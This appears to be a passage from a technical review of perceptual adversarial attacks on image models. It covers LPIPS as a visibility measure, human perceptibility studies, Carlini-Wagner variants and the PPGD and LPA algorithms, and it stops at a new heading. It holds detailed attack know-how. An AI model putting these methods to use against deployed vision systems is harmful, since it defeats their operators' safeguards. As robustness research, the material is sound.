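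Attack strength also explains part of the agreement between LPIPS and human judgement. Every attack becomes more visible as its perturbation limit grows, and LPIPS generally rises too, so almost any measure of size would correlate with perceptibility to some degree. The weaker result for L2 suggests that LPIPS is also better at comparing different types of change.

Even so, readers cannot tell how visible an attack will be from its LPIPS limit alone. With the same limit of 0.5, people noticed 9% of the PPGD images and 27% of the LPA images. LPA may use more of the allowed distance than PPGD, in which case its measured distances would also be larger and the correlation would still hold.

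Each attack in the study also targeted a classifier that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained to resist that attack. Perturbations that fool an ordinary classifier may look different, and the correlation might not be the same for them.

### Better classifiers and newer metrics

A modern classifier does not necessarily make a better metric network than AlexNet, which dates from 2012. Zhang and colleagues found that networks with stronger features for classification also tended to match human judgements better, but Kumar and colleagues found that this holds only among weak classifiers. Kumar and colleagues trained 722 networks on ImageNet pictures at 64 by 64 pixels, varying settings such as depth, width and length of training, and scored them on BAPPS with all channels weighted equally.

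Among modern networks with standard settings, the more accurate ones scored worse:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy at 64 by 64 | BAPPS score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 52.0% | 68.5% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 66.3% | 67.2% |

Both score below the 68.9% that AlexNet achieves without fitted weights. ResNet-6, a tiny network even less accurate than ResNet-18, reached 69.1%. The best results came from networks that classified only 20% to 40% of the pictures correctly. Kumar and colleagues stopped training some shallow ResNets after a few passes through the data, and these scored 70.2%, matching the best network that Zhang and colleagues trained directly on human choices.

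Kumar and colleagues tested several explanations and could not settle on one. They found no correlation between a network's sensitivity to distortions and its score. This counts against the natural guess that good classifiers learn to ignore distortions because blurring a photo of a dog doesn't change the correct label.

For an attacker, this matters most in the self-bounded case, where the target model is also the metric network. An accurate modern target is likely to match human judgement slightly less well than AlexNet does. EfficientNet-B5 scores 1.7 points below AlexNet but still 4 points above L2. Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar pattern on adversarial images, with AlexNet slightly ahead of ResNet-50.

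Other metrics define similarity differently. DISTS, introduced in *Image Quality Assessment* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020), also compares VGG activations, but it tolerates changes within a texture, such as replacing one patch of grass with another. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) presents a metric fitted to human judgements about the layout, pose and content of whole pictures, and this metric matches human judgements on such comparisons more often than LPIPS does. These metrics aren't necessarily better for stealth. For example, a viewer who flips between the original and the altered picture may notice that the grass has changed, even though both versions look natural.

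### Faint noise near the threshold of visibility

There is a mathematical reason to hope that LPIPS beats pixel norms even for very faint noise. When a perturbation is small, the activations change almost in proportion to it. Laidlaw and colleagues use this in one of their attacks, where they approximate their form of LPIPS by

$$d(x,\,x+\delta)\approx\|J\delta\|_2$$

The matrix $J$ contains the rate at which each normalised activation changes with each pixel value. Squaring the distance gives

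$$d^2\approx\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(J^\top J)_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j$$

The squared L2 norm is the special case in which $J^\top J$ is the identity matrix. In LPIPS the off-diagonal entries are generally not zero, so the distance also depends on the products $\delta_i\delta_j$, and therefore on the signs and positions of the pixel changes, which do not affect a pixel norm. Brightening and grain can therefore have different LPIPS distances even when both are faint.

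Whether those distances match human vision depends on $J$, which comes from a network trained to classify photographs. Nothing in that training makes the network's sensitivity to faint noise resemble a person's. Under the approximation, the distance also falls smoothly to zero as the perturbation shrinks, with no threshold marking where people stop noticing it.

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) studied the point at which people first notice a change to an image. They used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each with ten patterns of change. Two of the patterns came from fast gradient sign method and PGD attacks on the classifier Inception V3. Participants pressed a key to strengthen the pattern one step at a time and stopped when they could just see a difference. They could also step back to the original. Of 68 participants, 42 passed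 the attention checks.

If a distance matched human vision, it would be the same for every just-noticeable change to a given photograph. Pixel norms varied widely. On the cat, Sen and colleagues altered 288 red values by equal amounts, so for a given amount, the norm for each $p$ was the same wherever the changes fell. The changes became noticeable at a median of 62 levels out of 255 when they were scattered over the picture, but at 37 when they were around the eyes. On the macaw, people noticed the PGD pattern at an L2 of about 1,049 on the 0-to-255 scale, but a push of every value towards mid-grey only at about 4,402. These distances are equivalent to changing every value in the picture by about 2 and 8.5 levels.

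Two levels is a very small change. In Laidlaw and colleagues' study, people called only 7% of image pairs different when the L-infinity limit was 2/255. The two studies used different photographs, target models and viewing conditions. Sen and colleagues' participants could take their time and compare neighbouring steps, while Laidlaw and colleagues' participants had one second per picture. A limit that hides an attack from a casual viewer may not hide it from someone who can compare the image with the original.

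Sen and colleagues also tested a distance based on a neural network, the difference between the activations in Inception V3's last hidden layer, and found that it matched human judgement poorly. On the macaw, just-noticeable red dots produced a median distance of 1.8, while the just-noticeable PGD pattern produced 13.6. The attack targeted this same network, so it changed the activations a lot before people could see the pattern. No single limit on this distance suits both patterns, because a limit around 1.8 would stop the attack while it was still invisible, and a limit around 13.6 would allow dots that anyone could see.

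Sen and colleagues divided each distance by the same measure's distance between the original photograph and zero, then calculated how much the results varied across all just-noticeable images. The pixel norm with $p=3$ varied least, though still considerably, and the network distance varied most. This ranking is not very reliable because it depends on the division. A measure that gives small values relative to its distance from zero will vary little whether or not it matches human judgement.

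The distance in this experiment uses a single layer and no normalisation, so it is not LPIPS. That layer belongs to the target model, so the result is mainly a warning about self-bounded attacks. The PGD pattern might not stand out in the same way if AlexNet were used as a separate metric network, but Sen and colleagues didn't test this.

When Zhang and colleagues compared SSIM with a deep network trained without labels, they noticed that the network tended to score correlated noise, in which neighbouring pixels change together, as a smaller distortion than SSIM did, and that it was more sensitive to blur. Adversarial noise is often correlated to some extent, so a metric with this tendency could understate how visible it is.

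The weakest attacks in Laidlaw and colleagues' study come closest to directly testing LPIPS on faint adversarial noise. For five of the seven attacks, people called 6% to 8% of the pairs different, only slightly more than the 4.1% for identical pairs. So few real detections leave little for any metric to predict. Doubling the LPIPS limit for PPGD from 0.25 to 0.5 raised perceptibility from 7% to 9%, a difference that could easily be chance with roughly 670 annotations for each attack and strength. The same doubling for LPA raised perceptibility from 14% to 27%, which is too large an increase to dismiss as chance.

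## Adding LPIPS to the attack loss as a weighted penalty

The most direct way to use LPIPS in an attack is to put it in the place of L2 in the Carlini-Wagner objective. For an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for the image $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'\in[0,1]^n}\; d(x,x') + c\cdot \ell(x') \qquad\text{with}\qquad \ell(x') = \max\left(z_y(x') - \max_{i\ne y} z_i(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

Here $d$ is the LPIPS distance. The adversarial loss $\ell$ is the untargeted margin loss with its sign reversed, because the attacker now minimises it. It is the score of the correct class $y$ minus the highest score among the other classes, with a minimum of $-\kappa$. The constant $c$ again weights $\ell$ against $d$.

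### One iteration

The attacker starts from the original image, or from a slightly noisy copy, and repeats five steps:

1. Run the current image through the target model and compute the adversarial loss from its logits.
2. Run the same image through the metric network and compare its activations with those of the original, which gives the LPIPS distance.
3. Work backwards through each network to find how its term changes with every pixel value. The result is two gradients, each the size of the image.
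4. Multiply the adversarial gradient by $c$, add the LPIPS gradient, and move the image a small step in the opposite direction.
5. Clip the result, so that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1.

With $\eta$ for the step size, the update is

$$x' \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(x' - \eta\left(\nabla d(x,x') + c\,\nabla \ell(x')\right)\right)$$

Both networks stay frozen, and the attacker needs to compute the original's activations only once.

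In the earlier example of the cat photograph, the logits are 9 for "cat" and 6 for "dog". If the current image has an LPIPS distance of 0.01 and $c$ is 0.02, the objective is $0.01 + 0.02\times 3 = 0.07$. At the start, $x'$ equals $x$, so LPIPS is zero. This is its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and the first step follows only the adversarial gradient. After that, the LPIPS gradient generally pulls the image back towards the original.

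With $\kappa=0$, the adversarial loss and its gradient are both zero once "dog" has the highest score. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes this as the benefit of the margin loss, because the algorithm then only reduces the distance. This moves the image back toward the original until "cat" has the highest score again and the adversarial loss becomes positive. The attacker keeps the image with the lowest LPIPS among those that fooled the model.

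Such an image lies close to the decision boundary, where the two leading classes tie, so a small disturbance such as JPEG compression may restore the correct label. A larger $\kappa$ pushes the image further past the boundary but usually raises LPIPS. This trade-off appears in *DASH* (2026), which presents a method for combining existing attacks using learned weights. During training, the Carlini-Wagner attack lost much of its initial weight, largely because its gradient vanishes once the model is fooled. The combined attack then produced more confident mistakes that held up better against defences, with slightly more visible distortion.

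### Choosing c

A simplified case shows what $c$ does. Suppose that moving the cat photograph by an amount $s$ in the best direction gives an LPIPS distance of $0.01s^2$ and lowers the lead of "cat" from 3 to $3-s$. Up to $s=3$, the attacker minimises

$$0.01s^2 + c\,(3-s)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $s = 50c$. With $c=0.02$, the image moves only to $s=1$, where "cat" still leads by 2, so the attack fails however long it runs. With $c=0.06$, the image reaches the boundary at $s=3$, with an LPIPS of 0.09. Raising $c$ further doesn't change the best solution, because the adversarial loss stops decreasing beyond $s=3$.

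In practice, when $c$ is much too large, the image crosses the boundary far from the original, and the search may never find a closer crossing point. The attacker can still use Carlini and Wagner's binary search for the smallest $c$ that works, but with LPIPS, every step of every round requires running both the target model and the LPIPS network.

A value of $c$ that suits L2 is unlikely to suit LPIPS. If the LPIPS distance is typically a thousand times smaller than the L2 distance, $c$ has to be a thousand times smaller to keep the same balance. Switching from the squared to the unsquared form of LPIPS, or from AlexNet to VGG, also changes the scale.

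The target model also affects the balance. Doubling all its logits leaves every label unchanged but doubles the adversarial loss. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by dividing the lead of the correct class by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. If the third-highest logit in the cat example is 4, the result is $(9-6)/(9-4)=0.6$, and it stays at 0.6 when all the logits double.

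Rony and colleagues also point to earlier evidence that the best weight varies by orders of magnitude between images and between models, so a single $c$ for a whole test set will be far off for many images. Their attack, which supports LPIPS and other distances, replaces the search with a weight that changes during a single run. The weight on the adversarial term rises while the model's prediction is still correct and falls once it is wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues also adapt the weight in LPA, but their LPIPS penalty is zero until the image's LPIPS distance exceeds a set limit.

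### An early test on a defended network

In 2019, Jordan and colleagues ran a Carlini-Wagner attack with LPIPS as the distance. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that they had trained to resist noise of up to 8/255. It correctly labelled 81% of unaltered pictures and 38% of those altered by adversarial noise within that limit.

They ran the LPIPS attack in two versions, neither with any limit on the size of the change. In one, the attacker could only add noise. In the other, the attacker could also warp the picture, by choosing for each pixel a nearby point from which to take its colour. Both versions fooled the network on every image tried, at these distances:

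| Allowed changes | LPIPS as printed | 1 − SSIM as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.231 | 0.0383 |
| Noise and warping | 0.158 | 0.0245 |

The printed figures are probably not raw distances. For readability, Jordan and colleagues multiply LPIPS by 1,000 and 1 − SSIM by 100 when they report attacks with fixed limits, and on that scale noise of up to 8/255 has an LPIPS of 2.83. They don't repeat the scaling for the two LPIPS attacks, but they call these attacks vastly less perceptible by both measures, which can only be true if 0.231 and 2.83 are on the same scale. The raw LPIPS distances would then be about 0.00023 and 0.00016, a thousandth of the printed figures.

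The two versions used the same target and metric, so the difference in their results comes from the changes each allowed. Because the noise had no limit, noise alone could produce any valid image, including every image the second version found. Warping therefore helped by making good images easier to find. To move an edge by half a pixel, added noise has to change many colour values in a coordinated way, whereas a warp needs only a few small shifts in the same direction. The noise-only search ended at an LPIPS almost 50% higher than necessary, so its result reflects the limits of the search as well as the robustness of the network.

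LPIPS is fairly insensitive to warps, which might have favoured the second version. But SSIM, which is much more sensitive to them, also improved by about a third.

When the attacker faces fixed limits, warping lets it produce images that noise cannot. Noise can alter flat areas, where a warp would only copy the same colour, but at a sharp edge a warp can change a value by far more than a noise limit of 8/255 allows. On a network trained against both kinds of change, noise of up to 8/255 cut accuracy to 36.1%, with a raw LPIPS of 0.0028. When Jordan and colleagues also let each pixel's colour come from up to 0.4 pixels away, accuracy fell to 22.8% and LPIPS fell slightly, to 0.0026, even though the attack's objective did not include LPIPS.

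It is harder to tell how much the attack gained from minimising LPIPS directly. The two figures, 2.83 and 0.231, come from different networks, one trained to resist noise and warping and the other only noise. The attacks also had different goals, since PGD only keeps the change within a limit, whereas a Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the change under whichever distance metric it uses. An L2 version would therefore probably also have had a much lower LPIPS than PGD. Jordan and colleagues would have needed to run that version on the same network to isolate the effect of the metric.

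The factor of twelve also exaggerates the difference between the pictures. For small changes, LPIPS in its usual squared form grows with the square of the perturbation, so shrinking the same noise pattern to between a third and a quarter of its strength divides LPIPS by twelve.

### The Perceptual Carlini-Wagner attack

Fan, Khairuddin and colleagues (2025) also replace the norm with LPIPS in *Perceptual Carlini-Wagner Attack*, and test the attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, they report an LPIPS distance of 0.0002, compared with 0.3 for the original Carlini-Wagner attack and PGD.

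A baseline of 0.3 is surprisingly high for the original attack, which already keeps L2 small. Karli, Sen and Temizel (2022), in *Improving Perceptual Quality of Adversarial Images*, measured only 0.0033 for the same attack on a thousand ImageNet photographs, with Inception v3 as the target. Different target models, metric networks and settings of $c$ and $\kappa$ could all contribute to the gap. If 0.0033 is closer to what a well-tuned attack achieves, the LPIPS version's advantage shrinks from 1,500-fold to about 16-fold.

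Fan and colleagues then tested whether the altered images still fool a model after common image processing. Under JPEG compression and reduced colour depth, their attack did better than the original Carlini-Wagner attack and about as well as PGD. It did much better than both on defended models from RobustBench, a public collection of classifiers trained to resist attacks. Their abstract describes the success rates on these models as high but gives neither figures nor LPIPS distances. Without the distances, the success is difficult to interpret, since an attack with no limit on distortion can usually succeed by changing the picture more. The attack was no better than the original at fooling models other than the one its images were made for.

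Fan and colleagues call their images visually indistinguishable from the originals. The abstract supports this with the LPIPS distance and mentions no test with human viewers. The LPIPS distance is weak evidence here, because any attack that successfully minimises LPIPS will score well on it, whether or not people can see the change.

Adding LPIPS to the loss does not guarantee the lowest LPIPS distance. *DASH* compares two versions of its method on a defended CIFAR-100 model, one with LPIPS as the visibility term and one with SSIM. Both fooled the model on every image, but the SSIM version had the lower LPIPS distance, at 0.0139 compared with 0.0155. This may be because 1 − SSIM is about four times as large as LPIPS at these distances, so with equal weights the SSIM term would pull harder towards the original image. The method also mixes the outputs of existing attacks rather than adjusting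 each pixel freely, which limits the images it can produce.

### Four visibility terms in front of human viewers

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, ran one weighted attack with four different visibility terms and had people judge the results. Their targets were no-reference quality models, which rate how good a picture looks without seeing an undistorted version. The attack tries to change the rating while the picture itself appears unchanged:

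$$\max_{x'}\; -D(x,x') + c\,\left(q(x') - r\right)^2$$

Here $q$ is the model's rating and $r$ is the average rating people gave the original. The team used the L-infinity distance, SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS for $D$, with VGG as the metric network for LPIPS and DISTS.

They preferred a weighted penalty to a fixed limit partly because images at the same distance from the original can differ drastically in quality, so each picture would need its own limit. PGD also converged slowly with such distances and tended to use up the whole limit, which makes the change less likely to go unnoticed.

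In a Carlini-Wagner attack on a classifier, a computer can check whether each value of $c$ worked. Zhang, Li and colleagues needed people to judge whether the change was visible, and a larger $c$ did not always make it more visible, so they abandoned binary search for $c$. They ran the attack with 32 values of $c$ for each combination of 12 photographs, four target models and four visibility terms. Fifteen people compared the results with the originals, seeing each picture for one second with half a second of grey in between. A change counted as hidden if viewers missed it 75% of the time. Among the images with hidden changes, the team kept the one with the largest change in rating.

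This is a fairer test of a visibility term than comparing LPIPS scores, because human viewers set the limit and the effect on the target is the result. The team measured that effect with $R$, the average logarithm of the largest possible change in rating divided by the actual change. At zero, every hidden change would have moved the rating all the way to the far end of the scale, so lower values mean a stronger hidden attack:

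| Target model | L-infinity | SSIM | LPIPS | DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRISQUE (hand-designed statistics) | 0.41 | **0.38** | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| CORNIA (learned image patterns) | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.37 | **0.22** |
| Ma19 (four-layer network) | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.39 | **0.38** |
| UNIQUE (based on ResNet-34) | 0.21 | 0.15 | **0.09** | 0.12 |

No term hid changes best for every target. LPIPS was best only against UNIQUE, where the hidden changes typically moved the rating at least four fifths of the way to the end of the scale. Against BRISQUE, it did slightly worse than L-infinity. Zhang, Li and colleagues don't rank the terms, but averaging the columns gives 0.32 for LPIPS, 0.34 for SSIM, 0.37 for DISTS and 0.54 for L-infinity. With only 12 photographs, the gap between LPIPS and SSIM is far too small to show which is better.

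The disadvantage of L-infinity is larger and appears against three of the four models. The search may explain part of this disadvantage, because the L-infinity attack took a different kind of step from the others. The ranking may also differ for classifiers, because a classifier's label stays the same until the image crosses the decision boundary, whereas a quality rating moves a little with every small change.

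### Fooling the model first and reducing the change afterwards

An attacker can also fool the model first and reduce LPIPS afterward. Karli and colleagues start with a finished adversarial example from any attack and lower its LPIPS distance from the original image step by step, checking the target model's label after each step. When the correct label returns, they stop and keep the last image that still fooled the model. A later thesis, *Attack Independent Perceptual Improvement of Adversarial Examples* (Karlı, 2022), describes this as post-processing.

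The second stage needs no $c$, because the check on the label replaces the adversarial loss. But the two-stage method ends the first time it crosses back over the boundary, so its result depends heavily on where the first attack ended. A weighted attack that crosses back gets pushed out again and can continue towards a closer image.

Karli and colleagues tried the second stage with LPIPS, using VGG, and with L2. On the thousand ImageNet photographs, with Inception v3 as the target, the LPIPS distances were as follows:

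| First attack and share of images fooled | Before | After minimising LPIPS | After minimising L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, 60% | 0.0110 | 0.0026 | 0.0030 |
| The same method in many small steps, 90% | 0.0119 | 0.0028 | 0.0032 |
| Carlini-Wagner with L2, 100% | 0.0033 | 0.0017 | 0.0032 |

For the first two attacks, minimising L2 lowered LPIPS nearly as much as minimising LPIPS did. Those attacks had left a lot of unnecessary noise, and removing it reduced both distances. The Carlini-Wagner images had little L2 distance left to remove, and a second round of L2 minimisation barely changed them. Minimising LPIPS still halved their LPIPS distance, while L2 fell only from 0.38 to 0.37. This comparison isolates the metric's effect better than those by Jordan and Fan, because both second stages started with the same images and the same target, although the LPIPS steps were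 ten times smaller.

Results for the other target, ResNet-50, are less reliable because Karli and colleagues report the same twelve numbers for Carlini-Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10 and on the ImageNet photographs. One set is probably a copying error.

The method allows at most ten steps, and many runs probably hit that cap before they reached the boundary. On CIFAR-10, the steps are about 0.0001 per colour value. Ten of them can shorten a perturbation by roughly

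$$10\times 0.0001\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 0.055$$

and most of the L2 reductions that Karli and colleagues report for the two gradient sign attacks are 0.05 or 0.06. More steps might therefore have lowered the distances further.

Rounding is a bigger problem. On the ImageNet photographs, ten LPIPS steps change a value by only about 0.0001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a fortieth of one level on the 0-to-255 scale. Saving the image in an 8-bit format rounds each value to the nearest whole level, which can shift it by up to half a level and could easily erase the gain. Zhang, Li and colleagues avoided this by rounding their images before showing them to viewers.

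Karli and colleagues also scaled the first attack's perturbation at each pixel by how much the colours vary around it, which moves noise from smooth areas such as sky into busy ones such as foliage, where people notice it less. This fooled the model less often at a given strength, so they increased the strength until the success rate recovered. For the many-step attack on Inception v3, this scaling and the LPIPS stage together lowered LPIPS from 0.0119 to 0.0017, even though L2 rose from 1.08 to 1.23.

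## Keeping an attack within an LPIPS limit

With a weighted penalty, the attacker learns the final LPIPS distance only at the end. Keeping every image below a chosen distance requires a limit instead. Laidlaw and colleagues developed two attacks for this purpose, Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD) and the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA).

### The neural perceptual threat model

In this field, a threat model is the set of changes an attacker may make to an image. Laidlaw and colleagues would ideally allow every change that people cannot see, but they use LPIPS as a stand-in and call the result the neural perceptual threat model. For an original image $x$ and an LPIPS limit $\varepsilon$, the attacker may use any image in

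$$\left\{x'\in[0,1]^n : \|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|_2\le\varepsilon\right\}$$

Here $\phi$ is the long vector of normalised activations, so the distance is the unsquared, unweighted form of LPIPS. The attack succeeds if the target model mislabels one of these images. The paper acknowledges that people may notice a change at different distances in different images, but the attacks use the same $\varepsilon$ for every image.

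The definition allows any type of change, including noise, warping and recolouring, as long as the metric network's activations stay close to those for the original image. A printed sticker pasted over part of the picture would usually exceed the limit, even though people would still recognise the object.

On ImageNet-100, the subset of 100 classes used in the human study, nearly every photograph vulnerable to an L2 attack or a warping attack was also vulnerable to LPA. The photographs vulnerable to L2 and to warping overlapped only partly. The overlap with LPA doesn't establish that the images produced by the L2 and warping attacks were within the LPIPS limit.

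### Why stepping and projecting are harder with LPIPS

With L2, both moves of projected gradient descent, the step and the projection, are simple. The best step of length $\eta$ follows the loss gradient $g$,

$$\delta = \eta\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

and the projection shrinks the perturbation to the allowed length. Both formulas work because L2 charges the same price for a change wherever it falls and whatever the picture shows.

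The effect of a pixel change on LPIPS distance depends on the pixel and the current image. Changing one pixel may alter many activations, while the same change elsewhere alters almost none, and this pattern shifts as the image changes. The plain gradient can therefore use up much of the allowed distance on pixels where small changes increase LPIPS sharply. Scaling down a perturbation that exceeds the limit doesn't solve the projection problem either, because halving the perturbation doesn't exactly halve its LPIPS distance.

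The set of allowed images may also be non-convex, meaning that a blend of two allowed images can fall outside the limit. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that the projection has no closed-form formula for most distances other than the usual pixel norms, so standard PGD does not apply.

### The best step in PPGD

PPGD keeps the two moves of PGD but approximates both. For a small step $\delta$, the loss rises by about $g^\top\delta$, and the LPIPS distance between the images before and after the step is about $\|J\delta\|_2$, as in the earlier approximation for faint noise. The Jacobian $J$ now holds the activations' rates of change at the current image. The attacker then looks for the step that solves

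$$\max_{\delta}\; g^\top\delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|J\delta\|_2\le\eta$$

The number $\eta$ is the step size, measured in LPIPS. At the best step, the gradient of the objective must point the same way as the gradient of the constraint. Otherwise the attacker could slide along the edge of the allowed region and gain more. The objective has gradient $g$, and the squared constraint has gradient $2J^\top J\delta$, so for some number $\mu$

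$$J^\top J\,\delta = \mu\, g \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \delta = \mu\,(J^\top J)^{-1}g$$

Choosing $\mu$ so that the step has LPIPS size $\eta$ gives

$$\delta^* = \eta\,\frac{(J^\top J)^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top(J^\top J)^{-1}g}}$$

If $J$ is the identity matrix, this is the L2 step. Otherwise, the inverse matrix shrinks changes that the metric network is sensitive to and enlarges those that barely affect it.

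Take an image with two pixels, where $J$ is diagonal with entries 10 and 1. The metric network is ten times as sensitive to the first pixel as to the second. Suppose the loss gradient is (1, 1), so that both pixels are equally useful for fooling the target model, and the step size is 0.1. Then $J^\top J$ has entries 100 and 1, and $(J^\top J)^{-1}g$ is (0.01, 1). After scaling, the two candidate steps are:

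| Direction | Change to the two pixels | LPIPS size | Gain in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (0.00995, 0.00995) | 0.1 | 0.020 |
| Best step | (0.000995, 0.0995) | 0.1 | 0.100 |

For the same LPIPS distance, the best step gains five times as much. It changes the second pixel a hundred times more than the first. But if a human viewer were equally sensitive to both pixels, the best step would also be more visible.

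A weighted distance is easier to handle when its matrix is fixed. *Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) limits a perturbation by $\delta^\top M\delta\le\varepsilon^2$, where the matrix $M$ comes from a fixed set of overlapping wave patterns. The best step has the same form, an inverse matrix times the gradient, but $M$ stays the same for every image and every step, whereas with LPIPS $J$ changes after each step. The paper also derives a formula for the projection.

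### Finding the step without building the matrix

For a 224-by-224 colour photograph, $J^\top J$ has 150,528 rows and columns, or about 22.7 billion entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take about 90 gigabytes. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid storing the matrix by using the conjugate gradient method, which solves $J^\top J\delta=g$ with only products of the matrix and vectors.

Each product takes two operations. To get $Jv$ for some vector $v$, the attacker moves the image slightly in the direction $v$ and checks how much the activations change:

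$$Jv\approx\frac{\phi(x'+hv)-\phi(x')}{h}\qquad\text{with } h=0.001$$

A backward pass through the metric network then turns $Jv$ into $J^\top Jv$, so the matrix itself never has to exist in memory.

PPGD runs five iterations of this method for each step. In the two-pixel case, one iteration starting from zero gives the plain gradient direction, and two give the exact answer. A full photograph could need as many iterations as it has colour values, so five give only an approximation. Each extra iteration still raises the gain in loss per unit of LPIPS, apart from rounding errors.

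The whole attack then runs as follows:

1. Add a little Gaussian noise to the original, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so that the search doesn't start exactly where LPIPS is zero.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin loss at the current image.
3. Run five conjugate-gradient iterations to find the direction of the step.
4. Measure how fast the activations change in that direction, scale the step to LPIPS size $\eta$ and add it to the current image.
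5. If the image is now outside the limit, project it back.

Laidlaw and colleagues repeat steps 2 to 5 forty times in their tests. Step 4 of the printed algorithm mistakenly replaces the image with the scaled step instead of adding the step to the image. The main text describes the addition correctly. The printed algorithm also omits clipping, which a working attack needs to keep every colour value between 0 and 1.

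### Two ways to project

The projection in step 5 has to find an allowed image near the current one. Laidlaw and colleagues tried Newton's method and bisection. Newton's method uses the excess over the limit, $r(x')=d(x',x)-\varepsilon$, and repeats the update

$$x' \leftarrow x' - \left(r(x')+s\right)\frac{\nabla r(x')}{\|\nabla r(x')\|_2^2}$$

until the excess is zero or negative. The image moves in the direction that lowers LPIPS fastest, by just the amount that would be needed if the slope stayed constant. The small number $s=0.01$ makes the update aim slightly below the limit.

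Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the image has an LPIPS of 0.56. The update is then meant to lower LPIPS by 0.07. If the LPIPS gradient has length 0.2, the image moves by $0.07/0.2=0.35$ in L2. The gradient changes as the image moves, so the result may still be slightly over the limit, but two or three updates are usually enough.

Bisection searches the straight line between the original and the altered image for a point where the LPIPS distance from the original crosses the limit. It tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains a crossing, and repeats this ten times. The last point tested is then within about a thousandth of the line's length from a crossing. As printed, the algorithm returns this point whether or not it is within the limit, so the result can be slightly outside it.

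Bisection weakens the whole perturbation evenly, including the parts that do most to fool the target model, whereas Newton's method mainly removes the parts that LPIPS penalises most and can leave the rest almost untouched.

The appendix contradicts itself about which method produced the published results. One paragraph says that Newton's method was used throughout, and a later one says that bisection was. In the instructions for *perceptual advex*, the code released with the paper, the commands for the CIFAR-10 results select Newton's method. The ImageNet-100 commands don't specify a projection.

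The team appears to have used Newton's method there too. In a comparison of projections on ImageNet-100, PPGD left a classifier trained on LPIPS-limited attacks with 28.7% accuracy under Newton's method and 45.2% under bisection. In the main results, two such classifiers kept 29.2% and 31.1% accuracy under PPGD, much closer to the Newton figure.

### The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack

LPA doesn't solve for the best step at all. It uses a penalty that starts only at the limit:

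$$\max_{x'}\; m(x') - \lambda\max\left(0,\; d(x,x')-\varepsilon\right)$$

Here $m$ is the untargeted margin loss. The penalty is zero while LPIPS is within the limit, so the attacker optimizes only the margin. Above the limit, the penalty grows by $\lambda$ for each additional unit of LPIPS.

Like PPGD, the search starts from the original image plus a little noise. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the objective, scales it to an L2 length of 1 and converts the desired LPIPS step into a distance in pixel values. For the conversion, the attacker moves the image by an L2 distance of 0.1 along the gradient and measures the LPIPS distance between the images before and after the move. If that distance is 0.02, LPIPS changes by about 0.2 per unit of L2, so an LPIPS step of 0.05 needs an L2 move of about 0.25.

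This conversion relies on the unsquared form of LPIPS. With the squared form, the simple division would give the wrong step.

The step size shrinks tenfold over a round. With $T$ steps in the round, step $t$ has LPIPS size

$$\eta_t = \varepsilon\cdot 0.1^{\,t/T}$$

With a limit of 0.5 and forty steps, the first step is about 0.47 and the last is 0.05, so the attacker can cross almost the whole allowed distance in the first step and then make smaller corrections.

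The penalty weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.01. If the image is outside the limit at the end of a round, the attacker multiplies $\lambda$ by ten and runs another round. There are five rounds, so $\lambda$ can reach 100. Unlike Carlini and Wagner's binary search, which can also lower its weight, LPA only raises $\lambda$. If the final image is still outside the limit, the attacker projects it back within the limit, which can restore the correct label and make the attack fail.

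In the two-pixel case, $\lambda$ must exceed a certain value to keep the attack within the limit. The best direction increases the loss by about 1.005 per unit of LPIPS. When $\lambda$ is 0.01, 0.1 or 1, the penalty grows more slowly than the loss, so going further beyond the limit still improves the objective. When $\lambda=10$, the penalty grows faster, and the best solution is exactly on the limit.

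With a limit of 0.1, that solution is the same point as PPGD's best step, (0.000995, 0.0995). The loss gradient and the LPIPS gradient are parallel there, so moving along the limit does not increase the loss. LPA can approach this point by taking many plain gradient steps, without solving any equations that involve $J$. Its first step is inefficient because no penalty applies yet, but later steps can correct the direction. In a real network, $J$ changes during an attack, and the two attacks may end at quite different images.

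Both attacks require only the values and gradients of $\phi$, so Ghazanfari and colleagues could run them with their hardened metric in place of LPIPS.

### What the attacks cost

Most of the computing time goes into forward passes, which run an image through a network, and backward passes, which compute gradients. Ordinary PGD needs one of each per step. Laidlaw and colleagues give formulas for the self-bounded and externally bounded forms of each perceptual attack. With forty steps, five conjugate-gradient iterations, five rounds of LPA and three Newton updates per projection, the formulas give:

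| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 40 |
| PPGD, self-bounded | 480 | 440 |
| PPGD, externally bounded | 520 | 520 |
| LPA, self-bounded | 405 | 205 |
| LPA, externally bounded | 605 | 405 |

The self-bounded forms save passes because a single run through the network provides both the logits and the activations for LPIPS.

The counts weight all passes equally, which overstates the computation that externally bounded PPGD needs. It makes only 40 forward and 40 backward passes through the target model, one of each per step. The remaining passes go through the metric network, AlexNet, which takes far less computation than a ResNet-50 target. LPA needs 200 forward and 200 backward passes through the target, so it may take longer than PPGD even where their total counts are similar.

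### Whose activations set the limit

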